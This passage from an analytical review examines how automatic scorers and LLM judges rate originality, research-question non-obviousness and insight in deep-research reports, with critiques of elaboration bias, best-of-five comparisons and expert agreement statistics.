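*Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration* notes that researchers in other fields already knew that an early version of the method was biased by response length. Human ratings may have a similar problem. In *Fifty years later and still working*, Forthmann and Doebler rediscovered formulas from 1970 that scored a creativity test from features such as word counts and average word length, much like Page's proxes. If these formulas predict human scores, those scores must also vary with the same features.

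Newer scorers are trained on human ratings. *OCSAI* (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) is an OpenAI model further trained on about 27,000 rated answers. *CLAUS* (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) is XLM-RoBERTa, another language model, trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages. Correlations with human ratings can exceed 0.8 for answers set aside from the same data, but are lower for new data. On about 50,000 German answers, Saretzki and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.46 for CLAUS and 0.55 for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. General-purpose models did about as well on more practical problems. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six such models rate 1,103 ideas about workplace problems and saving water. The models' average ratings had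 a correlation of 0.50 with those of three trained people.

People wrote all the answers in both of these studies. A scorer that did well on human answers may do much worse when a language model writes some of the answers. In Domanti and colleagues' data, OCSAI's correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for people's answers but 0.28 once ChatGPT's were included.

### Cutting answers to their core idea

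Domanti and colleagues used 4,813 answers in Italian about uses for a shoe and a fork. Of these, 1,265 came from 81 psychology students and 3,548 came from 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. Most of the same researchers had assembled the answers for an earlier study, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues' *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), taking the students' answers from an existing dataset and collecting ChatGPT's themselves. The students spoke their answers, and a researcher transcribed them. ChatGPT typically wrote a label and then an explanation, such as "Doorstop – a heavy shoe can prevent doors from slamming."

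Two trained raters scored the answers without being told which were ChatGPT's. The new study added scores from OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself, which received the same instructions as the human raters. For each scorer, the researchers used that scorer's ratings to split the students by average originality into a more creative and a less creative half.

They then cut each answer to its core idea, so that the doorstop answer would become just "Doorstop", and had the three automatic scorers rate the results. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is halfway between the two student groups' scores, as a rough estimate for the average student.

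| Scorer | Text scored | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students | Midpoint for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Whole answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| OCSAI | Whole answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 | 2.66 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | Whole answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 | 3.03 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.03 |
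| ChatGPT-4o | Whole answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 | 2.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

All three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT's whole answers first, while the human raters ranked the more creative students first. After the answers were cut, the automatic scorers also ranked the more creative students first, though OCSAI's result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). ChatGPT-4o's rating of ideas from its own model changed the most, falling from 3.49 to 2.06, while its ratings of the students' ideas fell by only about 0.3.

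Domanti and colleagues call the preference for ChatGPT's whole answers *self-preference bias*, but CLAUS is built on a model that wrote none of the ideas. A better name is *elaboration bias*, a tendency to give longer and more detailed answers higher originality scores than their ideas deserve. This bias could also affect older comparisons. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 both more original and more elaborate than 151 people. OCSAI scored the originality, so GPT-4's greater elaboration may partly explain its higher originality scores.

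### Do models still lead after the cut?

Tang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found elaboration bias in a study of 202 students in Germany, who worked in pairs, with Google, or with ChatGPT. Human judges gave the pairs the highest originality scores, but an automatic scorer rated the ideas produced with ChatGPT higher. The researchers then adjusted for the number of characters in each answer. Dolan (2025), in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, reports that ChatGPT's advantage disappeared, while Domanti and colleagues say only that it became significantly smaller. Like length control in AlpacaEval, this adjustment also removes credit for ideas that need more words.

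Arora and colleagues (2025) shortened the answers instead, as Domanti and colleagues later did. For example, they reduced a response describing a shoe filled with fine sand, pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks to "Portable Zen Garden". OCSAI still rated the ideas of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than people's.

Most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the table comes from how the two studies grouped people. Arora and colleagues compared the models with all their human participants together. OCSAI's scores in the table also put ChatGPT's core ideas ahead of the average student's, at 2.77 against about 2.63. The students' average would reach 2.77 only if the more creative half had supplied more than 90% of the students' answers. Under OCSAI, cutting the answers to their core ideas reduced ChatGPT's lead over the average student from about 0.21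 to 0.14. With CLAUS the lead vanished, and with ChatGPT-4o as the scorer the average student moved ahead.

Domanti and colleagues defend splitting the students into a more creative and a less creative half because an average hides how much people differ. But the upper half of any group would outscore even a model exactly as original as the average person, because the researchers chose that half for its high scores. After the cut, OCSAI's scores rose by 0.10 for the more creative half and fell by 0.16 for the less creative half. This is suspicious because the only change the paper describes to the students' answers is removing an opening "as". The two halves may have had different members in the two analyses. A fairer test would divide the students by how original their ideas for the shoe were, then compare their ideas for the fork with the model's.

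The models' ideas may have differed too. "Portable Zen Garden" is more imaginative than "Plant pot", "Phone holder" and most of the other labels in a ChatGPT chat that Domanti and colleagues print. The phrase is also catchy, so cutting an answer to three words does not remove all of its style.

Two other studies suggest that elaboration explains only part of the models' lead in automatic scores. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded answers from seven models to be less verbose while keeping the core ideas. They then used OCSAI, CLAUS and two measures of semantic distance to compare these answers with those of 30 people. The rewording reduced the models' typical lead in originality from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80.

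Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, limited answers to five words when they asked 24 students and 24 models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models averaged 1.74 words per answer and the students 1.64, so length could hardly have mattered, yet OCSAI rated the models as clearly more original. However, the students were writing in a second language, and inventing words is a different task from finding uses for a fork.

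*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that models beat the average person in most comparisons but that the best people still beat the models. Arora's and Domanti's studies are consistent with this.

### What the cut removes

Cutting each answer to its core idea treats ChatGPT's answers and students' answers unequally. One of ChatGPT's answers was "Improvised musical instrument", with an explanation that a shoe filled with pebbles or rice becomes a maraca. The cut keeps the vague label and deletes the explanation. One student suggested gluing many shoes together sideways to make a wheel for playing with, and because that answer has no label, the whole idea stays. A scorer that rates the wheel above "Improvised musical instrument" may judge the shortened texts correctly but still misjudge which idea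 is more original. The cut may therefore have replaced a bias toward ChatGPT's style with a bias against it.

The human raters could have helped to settle this, but they never scored the core ideas. When they scored the whole answers, they ranked the same group first as the automatic scorers did after the cut. But 94% of their scores were 2, so they did not distinguish among about 4,500 of the 4,813 answers. They agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.93), which suggests that they recognized the same exceptions. Thirteen of the students' answers and six of ChatGPT's scored 4 or more. Since ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many answers, a student's answer was about six times as likely to score that high. For anyone looking for insight, this is more informative than the difference between the average scores of 1.99 and 2.11.

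The human raters could also see how often an idea came up, because they scored the answers from a single alphabetical list for each object. If many of the 81 chats suggested a plant pot, raters would rightly have marked it as common. A model such as CLAUS scores each answer by itself, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about which uses are unusual.

Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSERAG*, measure uncommonness directly. A language model puts different wordings of the same idea into one group, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" for a brick. If *m* of *N* participants suggest an idea, then

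rarity = 1 − m / N

An idea's originality can be scored as the share of people who did not suggest it. An idea that 40 of 100 people suggest scores 0.60, and one that a single person suggests scores 0.99. Adding an explanation does not change the score unless it moves the answer into a different group of answers counted as the same idea. The participants' overall originality scores, calculated by a similar method, had a correlation of 0.89 with scores based on human grouping. But a useless idea can also be rare, and people disagree about what counts as the same idea. For example, "musical instrument" and "maraca" might be one idea or two. One trained annotator sorted a set of answers into about 400 groups per task, and another sorted the same answers into 231.

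A better test of elaboration bias would present each idea, whether from ChatGPT or a student, both as a plain phrase and as a label with an explanation. Blind human raters would score both versions. If a scorer preferred the explained version and the human raters did not, elaboration would be the likely cause.

### Which answers have a core

In an essay, the insight may be in the elaboration. If ChatGPT answered the hospital question in the style it used for forks, it might write "Patient mix" and then explain that other doctors send the best surgeons the cases nobody else will take. Someone who kept only the label would lose the explanation of why a *better* hospital has more deaths, and a reader could not tell whether the writer had understood it.

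Cutting an answer down to its core idea works best when the answer is a list of separate ideas, such as possible uses, names for a product, or candidate causes of a fault. A reader can usually judge the originality of each item from one sentence, and the same may be true of some research questions. Even then, the sentence should keep any detail that makes the idea different, and everyone's answers should have the same length limit. Two editors could shorten each answer separately, and researchers could leave out any answer where the editors disagreed about the core idea.

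An explanation needs at least a claim and a reason for it, as in "Better surgeons have more deaths because other doctors send them the sickest patients." A proof, a weighing of conflicting evidence or a synthesis of several findings should stay whole, because its contribution is in how the parts fit together.

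## Judging whether a research question or idea is non-obvious

A research question usually fits in one sentence, so elaboration can't influence a judge much. But the judge has to know the field to tell which questions its researchers would have asked anyway, whereas almost anyone can see that using a fork as a bridge for ants is unusual.

### How well experts agree

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and from an AI system. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the study involved 104 researchers and seven topics related to prompting language models. It compared 49 ideas from people, 49 from the AI system, and 49 that a person had picked from the system's output. Si, Yang and Hashimoto put all the proposals into a uniform style, and reviewers rated them without knowing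 their origin. The AI's ideas were rated more novel, and the difference in feasibility was not significant. However, the AI's entries were selected from many ideas it had generated, while each person contributed only one.

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) later calculated how well the reviewers had agreed when scoring the novelty of 98 of these ideas from 1 to 10. Two experts rating the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within a point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 or 0.26, depending on how it weighted the disagreements.

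Low agreement among experts limits how well an automatic score can match their ratings. We can't expect a program that rates ideas like another expert to match any one expert better than the experts match each other, because each expert has quirks that nobody else shares. Liu and colleagues apply this limit to their own program, whose scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average ratings, and conclude that the program approaches the practical maximum.

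This seems too generous. An average of several ratings has fewer quirks than a single rating, and a program may have fewer than a person. Suppose each rating combines a view that all experts share with an independent error, and let r be the correlation between two experts. A program that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of √r with one expert. Its correlation with the average of k experts would be

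√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

If r is 0.26, about the same as alpha, the maximum is 0.51 for one expert, 0.64 for an average of two and 0.72 for an average of three. A program that only imitates an expert will agree with the experts no more than they agree with each other. A better program could agree with them more, and 0.37 is well below all three maximums.

### Experts against LLM judges

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared expert and LLM judgments of non-obviousness itself. They used research questions rather than full ideas because judging a full idea also requires judging whether its method would work.

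Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, starts from 746 computer science papers published since January 2025, all among the most cited tenth of their subfield. Papers don't always state their research question, so the researchers had language models reconstruct it. One model picked the earlier papers that had most influenced each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the paper's contributions, and another model identified gaps in the earlier work that those contributions filled. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 1,434 questions linking the gaps to the contributions. I will call these the authors' questions because real authors had pursued them. People checked 50 of them against the papers and approved them all.

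Six models then read the same earlier papers and wrote five questions each. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question for originality, for addressing a gap, and for non-obviousness on this scale:

- 0: a trivial follow-up that any reader would propose
- 1: a somewhat obvious extension
- 2: a question that takes thought to formulate
- 3: a striking angle that the earlier papers do not hint at

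The judge scored questions either one at a time (*standalone* scoring) or with the authors' question side by side with a model's five (*comparative* scoring). In both cases, the researchers compared the authors' question with the model's highest-scoring one. GPT-5.5 did best. With Gemini as the judge, it won on non-obviousness in 44.5% of comparisons under standalone scoring and 79.3% under comparative scoring. With DeepSeek as the judge, the figures were 43.3% and 53.3%.

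For 50 of the authors' questions, two experts also chose between that question and GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which.

| Judge | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

One pair of questions started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The authors' question was how to use tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, in training language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the "entering-king" rule. Both experts chose the authors' question, and both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

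The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, and the two LLM judges agreed with each other on 52%. An expert and an LLM judge agreed on 22% to 40%. These percentages depend heavily on each judge's overall preference, which kappa takes into account. Kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the LLM judges, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and an LLM judge. So the LLM judges had the opposite overall preference from the experts, and their verdicts on individual pairs would hardly help predict the experts' choices.

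The experts are not a very reliable standard either. Expert 1 preferred the authors' question by 39 pairs to 7, which is unlikely to be chance, but Expert 2 preferred it by only 28 to 19, which could easily be chance. With only two experts, it is hard to know which is more typical.

### Five chances against one

The automatic comparison favors the models because each model has five chances to beat a single question. If a judge scored all six questions at random without ties, each question would be equally likely to come first, so the model would win five times in six, or 83% of the time.

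Ties are common on a four-point scale, so random scoring would produce fewer wins. Suppose a judge ignores the content of the questions and scores each one at random, with a 30% chance of a 1, a 60% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 3. The table compares this imaginary judge's results with the real results for GPT-5.5.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | Authors' question wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no ties | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
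| Random, with the probabilities above | 54.5% | 39.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek, standalone | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek, side by side | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini, standalone | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini, side by side | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

DeepSeek's side-by-side results are almost the same as the imaginary judge's. DeepSeek's scores were not random, since random scores would give every model the same win rate, and one of the Qwen models won only 31.2%. But GPT-5.5's win rate with DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek rated a typical GPT-5.5 question as less obvious than the authors'.

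Gemini's side-by-side results suggest a real preference among the six questions. If Gemini had no preference, each question would rank first alone equally often. The authors' question ranked first alone in 8.3% of cases, so some question would rank first alone in about six times that, or 50%. In the other 50%, at least two of the six would tie for first, and the authors' question would be among them at least a third of the time. It would therefore tie for first in at least 17% of all cases, but it did so in only 12.4%.

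Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that side-by-side scoring amplifies the judges' preference for the models' questions, because it turns many ties into wins for the models. Some of these extra wins would occur even if the judges had no preference, because when a judge spreads its scores out more, one of five questions is more likely than a single question to score highest.

The best-of-five problem affects all the automatic win rates and the comparisons of average scores. It also affects the LLM judges' 82% and 52% on the 50 pairs, because GPT-5.5's question in each pair was the best of five, presumably by the judges' own scores. It does not inflate the experts' preference for the authors' questions, because the experts compared one question with one other, and choosing GPT-5.5's best question should have helped GPT-5.5 if the judges' scores tracked the experts' preferences at all.

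Taking the best of five is reasonable if a researcher plans to ask for five suggestions and use one. But then the researcher should choose the best one, since an LLM judge might choose differently. To compare typical questions, picking one of the five at random would be enough.

### Advantages of the authors' questions

Other parts of the design also favored the authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their questions after reading what the papers had done, so a question could contain part of the solution. One pair of questions was about speculative sampling, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The authors' question was how a deliberate bias could save good drafts that unbiased methods reject. This question already contains most of an idea, which a model that had read only the earlier paper would have had to invent.

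The models also had instructions not to introduce themes from outside the earlier papers, so GPT-5.5 could hardly have moved from AlphaZero to language models, as the authors did. The authors' papers were highly cited, so the experts may have recognized some of the questions or compared GPT-5.5 with unusually successful human researchers.

The experts also may not always have been judging non-obviousness. In another pair, the paper's question was how to adapt and improve an existing training method for small multimodal models. GPT-5.5's question was how much performance the method loses without a particular correction term. Both experts chose the paper's question as less obvious, but adapting a known method to another kind of model is a fairly standard next step. They may have chosen that question because its answer would matter more.

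### Narrow questions

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this with embeddings, the vectors behind semantic distance. They expected narrow questions to be more similar to the earlier papers' contributions, but the authors' questions were the most similar. For questions based on one earlier paper, the authors' questions had an average similarity of 0.61 with one embedding model, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the six language models' questions. A second embedding model gave the same result.

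A likely explanation is that embeddings respond to shared subject matter. A broad question about a paper's main topic shares many words with a summary of the paper. A question about the entering-king rule introduces words that the summary lacks, so it appears far from the summary even though it concerns a small detail. A scorer based on semantic distance would therefore have rated the models' questions as more original than the authors'.

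The researchers then asked the LLM judges directly how *source-bound* each question was, from 0 for a broader problem or new direction to 3 for a question that directly studies or modifies the earlier paper's own contribution. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.17 and the authors' questions averaged 0.47. The comparison used the least source-bound of each model's five questions, which favored the models, but they still did worse. The judges could evidently detect narrowness when asked about it.

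Gemini rated the authors' question as less source-bound in 82% of the 50 pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. Sinhahajari and colleagues report that these verdicts agreed strongly with the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness. The agreement was 72% and 76% with Expert 1, but only 46% and 50% with Expert 2. Always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 78% of the time and Expert 2 56% of the time. The source-boundedness scores therefore match the experts' general preference for the authors' question but do not predict well which pairs were exceptions.

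Removing the restrictive instructions made Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions broader. Gemini's rating of their source-boundedness fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions, but its rating of their non-obviousness also fell, from 1.81 to 1.46. Gemini may have been treating specific detail as a sign of non-obviousness. The experts judged 50 pairs with the new questions and still preferred the authors' questions 62% and 56% of the time, so narrowness was probably not their only objection to Gemini's questions.

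### Similar reasons, different verdicts

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a larger test, RINoBench, from reviews of 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They excluded papers whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than a point, then converted the average scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into an idea and combined the reviewers' comments into one justification. Seven models, including that one, then received each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and gave a novelty score and a justification.

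The models' justifications contained 85% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75% to 86% of their points about what was new, and the models invented few points. But they scored the ideas poorly. The main measure was *macro-averaged F1*, which combines how many of the ideas in a category a model finds with how often its guesses for that category are right, then gives all five categories equal weight. GPT-5 did best with 17.2 out of 100, which is below the roughly 18.5 expected from guessing at random among the five scores. Its scores were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category.

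This gap may exist partly because the measure of shared points doesn't penalize extra ones. The o3 model made more than twice as many points about known work as the reviewers did. A model that lists every similarity and difference will include most of what a reviewer says, but it still has to judge which ones matter. Schopf and Färber also kept only justifications that the ideas and abstracts supported, which made the reasons easier to reproduce. The scores may have been harder to reproduce because the reviewers had read whole papers, including the experiments, while the models saw only a summary of the idea.

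Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, gave models even less information, only the sentences in which a paper's introduction describes what is new. They compared the models' written assessments with reviews of 1,684 papers and concluded that the models had a limited understanding of novelty. Their measure of correctness compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments, so a model could get full marks on this measure while criticizing what the reviewers praised. They separately measure whether the model's comments resemble the reviewers' comments.

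### Looking up earlier work

LLM judges have assessed novelty better when given a precise definition of it and the most relevant earlier papers. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) defines an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new area. Two of the researchers labeled 51 ideas using this definition and agreed with a kappa of 0.68.

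Their program searches for papers by keyword and by similar passages, then uses embeddings to narrow the results to 100. GPT-4o chooses the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, then uses 15 labeled examples to help decide whether the idea is novel. On 32 test ideas, its verdicts matched the researchers' 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. This is close to the researchers' agreement with each other and much better than the results on RQ-Bench and RINoBench.

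The test was easier in some ways. The same two people labeled the examples and the test ideas, most of the ideas came from one AI system, and the researchers left out ideas they had disagreed on. The sample was also small, with only 32 ideas. The program got 26 right, a prompt from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system got 25, and a simple prompt without examples got 22.

In a separate test, the program recognized 90% of 58 ideas known not to be novel. It recognized only 14% when it chose the ten papers by general relevance, even though about eight of the ten were the same in both cases. Most of the ideas came from published papers, so the program's verdict may have depended on whether its search found the source paper. The 90% is not a measure of overall accuracy, because a program that called every idea unoriginal would have scored 100%.

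Liu and colleagues' program also depends on what its search finds. It divides an idea into claims, finds the most similar earlier work for each, and gives a higher novelty score when the similarities are low. One idea it scored was to resolve conflicting evidence by "probabilistic opinion pooling", which statisticians have long known as linear opinion pooling. The search missed the older work because of the different name, and the program gave the idea 9.79 on a ten-point scale, while the experts' average was 5.67.

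In *GROUND, ITERATE, TRACE*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search helps LLM judges. Three judges rated the originality of Si, Yang and Hashimoto's ideas from memory, then rated how far ten retrieved papers had already used each idea's method. The table combines these results with those of Liu and colleagues, which cover 93 of the same ideas.

| Scorer | Searches earlier papers | Rank correlation with experts |
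|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.46 |
| Three judges with ten retrieved papers | Yes | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 0.39 |
| Program that compares separate claims | Yes | 0.38 |
| The same three judges from memory | No | 0.36–0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.09 |

The search made little difference to the three judges, and GPT-5.2 did best without one. But with fewer than 100 ideas, the differences among the top five rows could be due to chance.

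A search may still add something that a judge's memory lacks. On about 2,700 other ideas, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between judges' memory-based ratings and search-based scores. If the same were true of Si, Yang and Hashimoto's ideas, averaging the two would raise the correlation with experts to about 0.46. When scores were averaged for each of 14 combinations of system and model, the correlation was 0.79, so the two methods agree better about which systems produce novel ideas than about which ideas are novel. They can still disagree about systems. The memory-based ratings put ideas from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 ahead of those from a system called The AI Scientist, at 6.38 to 4.69, but the search-based scores put The AI Scientist ahead, at 5.81 to 5.36.

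Even a perfect search could show only how an idea differs from earlier work, not whether the difference would have been obvious to patent law's person of ordinary skill. Under Shahid and colleagues' definition, applying a known method to a new area is novel, even if it is the first thing anyone in the field would try.

A more direct test is to give many competent people the same earlier papers and see whether any of them ask the question. RQ-Bench does something similar with models instead of people. An LLM judge scored how closely each model's best question matched the authors' question, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (fully covers it). The six models averaged between 1.00 and 1.33, where 1 means the same topic but a different question. They rarely arrived at the authors' questions even with five attempts, which suggests that those questions were not obvious from the earlier papers. The ban on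 outside themes must explain some of the misses, though. Researchers could also test GPT-5.5's questions by counting how many of the other models asked each one. A question that all of them asked was probably obvious, but one that none of them asked might be insightful or merely odd.

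## Scoring insight and synthesis in long research reports

*Deep research agents* are AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Unlike a research question, a synthesis can run to several pages, so a grader must find the passages that explain something among many that only report facts, then decide how much they are worth. Several benchmarks use an LLM judge for this and publish a separate score for insight or analysis.

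### How RACE grades a report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, assembled 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Their grading method, RACE, has four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight (also called depth), instruction-following and readability. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each report in four steps:

1. The judge decides how much each dimension matters for the task and assigns weights that add up to 1. The researchers average its weights over several attempts.
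2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria specific to the task and weights those too. For a task about remote work and commercial property, one criterion for comprehensiveness is whether the report examines differences between cities.
3. The judge reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and gives both a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
4. A program combines the scores into a weighted total for the report, T, and another for the reference, R.

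The final score is

100 × T / (T + R)

so a report exactly as good as the reference scores 50.

One sample task in the judge's instructions, about investing in charging stations for electric cars, has weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose the reference gets 8 on everything, while a report gets 6 for comprehensiveness, 5 for insight and 8 for the other two. Then T is 6.35, R is 8 and the final score is 44.3. If the report's analysis improved enough to match the reference's 8 for insight, the final score would rise only to 48.1. Small differences in RACE scores can therefore represent large differences in quality.

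Du and colleagues added reference reports for comparison because the judge gave nearly every report a high score when it scored them one at a time. The references came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which they also tested and which is built on the same model as the judge. That system ranked first, with a score of 48.88.

### How well RACE agrees with experts

In the human study, three experts graded four systems' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. The more than 70 experts, who had master's degrees, spent 225 hours in total, or about 22 minutes per review. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes, so the experts may have skimmed.

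The table shows how often each method's choice between two reports matched the experts' choice, and how closely its average scores for the four systems followed the experts' averages.

| Method | Agreement on pairs | Correlation of system averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a score from 0 to 10 | 58.9% | 0.989 |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% | 0.975 |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% | 0.987 |
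| RACE without weights | 71.1% | 0.997 |
| RACE | 71.3% | 0.995 |
| One expert compared with another | 68.4% | – |

RACE agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The reference report helped most, and the weights made almost no difference. The correlations in the last column are high, but they come from only four systems, and even simply asking for a score gave 0.989. On single tasks, RACE's average correlation with the experts was 0.60. That figure leaves out 13 of the 50 tasks, on which the experts' scores were so inconsistent that their intraclass correlation was negative.

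The experts rated all four dimensions and overall quality, but Du and colleagues report agreement only for overall quality. So RACE could match the experts' overall preferences even if its insight score does not measure insight.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a check of separate criteria. Five people with research experience read ten reports on DeepResearch Bench tasks and marked each of an LLM judge's 254 scores, together with its reasoning, as reasonable or unreasonable. All five accepted 225 of the scores (88.6%), and Gwet's AC1 was 0.95. But people tend to accept a score after reading a plausible justification for it, so this is weaker evidence than if they had scored the reports independently. The annotators also rarely agreed about which scores were wrong. They made only 32 objections, spread over 29 scores, so at least 26 of those scores had a single objector, and a version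 of kappa for several raters would be 0.07 at most.

### Is insight a separate measurement?

Du and colleagues' published averages for 16 systems suggest that their four dimensions are not independent, although they call them orthogonal. The insight score has a correlation of 0.99 with comprehensiveness, 0.91 with instruction-following and 0.83 with readability. Insight scores range from 20.75 to 48.50, yet a straight line based on comprehensiveness predicts them with a typical error of about one point. The researchers argue that the dimensions are "somewhat decoupled" because OpenAI's agent beat Gemini's on instruction-following while losing overall, but the instruction-following margin was only 0.09 points (49.27 to 49.18).

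Gemini's scores, 48.50 for insight and 48.53 for comprehensiveness, are not good evidence that the two overlap. Gemini also produced the reference reports, so it should score close to 50 on every dimension. OpenAI's scores, 45.25 and 46.87, are more informative. But even without these two leading systems, the correlation is 0.98.

Part of the overlap between comprehensiveness and insight comes from their definitions. The judge's instructions define comprehensiveness as "the breadth, depth, and relevance of information coverage", and their definition of insight begins with depth. A judge could reasonably reward the same detailed passage under both criteria.

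Halo could add to this, because the judge scores all the criteria in one call. Scoring that way roughly doubled halo in Sunkavalli's essay study.

Comprehensiveness and insight may also occur together. The 16 systems range from small models with a search tool to dedicated research agents, and the stronger systems may well be better at both finding facts and explaining them. A synthesis also needs findings to combine. Averaging over 100 tasks hides any reports that were broad but shallow, or narrow but insightful. The experts' ratings would allow a better test, because RACE would show evidence of discriminant validity if its insight scores matched the experts' insight ratings better than their comprehensiveness ratings.

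Length could also raise both scores. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths for four systems' reports on 100 questions, along with scores from an LLM judge on a scale from 0 to 4. To score redundancy, the judge compared up to 30 pairs of paragraphs per report, looking for repeated views, examples or wording. A higher score means less repetition.

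| System | Length in tokens | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Lack of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 2.96 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.22 | 3.15 |

Perplexity's reports were the shortest and scored lowest for both comprehensiveness and insight. OpenAI's were more than five times as long and scored 0.41 higher for comprehensiveness, but only 0.05 higher for insight. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the insight score, though four systems are too few to be sure. Gemini's reports were the longest and the most repetitive, so some of their length was probably padding.

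These insight scores are also imprecise. On single reports, the judge's quality scores differed from the average of three experts' scores by 0.72 points, while the best and worst systems' insight scores differed by only 0.42. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random errors but not any consistent bias in the judge's scores. Qwen's lead deserves some caution because Fan and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on 120 of Qwen's reports, and several of them work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

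### Scoring reasoning and synthesis separately

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits insight into two dimensions. *Reasoning* covers analytical depth, stated assumptions and valid inferences. *Synthesis* covers how well a report integrates its findings and how useful the result is for the task. The benchmark has 40 tasks, reports from nine systems, and 1,099 criteria that people reviewed before grading began.

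The judge, GPT-5.5, scores *responsiveness*, which is roughly equivalent to coverage, by checking each report separately against the task's requirements. For reasoning and synthesis, it compares two reports at a time. It first identifies the claims in each report and how they support one another, then finds the passages relevant to each guideline and lists the important differences. It then decides which report is better on that guideline and by how much. It repeats the comparison with the reports in the opposite order, and a model related to Bradley–Terry converts the verdicts into scores. The judge has explicit instructions not to pick an overall winner and copy that verdict to every guideline.

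A member of the project team also compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them or what the judge had decided. The judge's overall preference matched the reviewer's in 69 pairs (86%). Agreement was 79% for reasoning, 73% for synthesis, 68% for readability, 65% for responsiveness and 59% for evidence. The reviewer called seven pairs ties, but the judge picked a winner in all seven.

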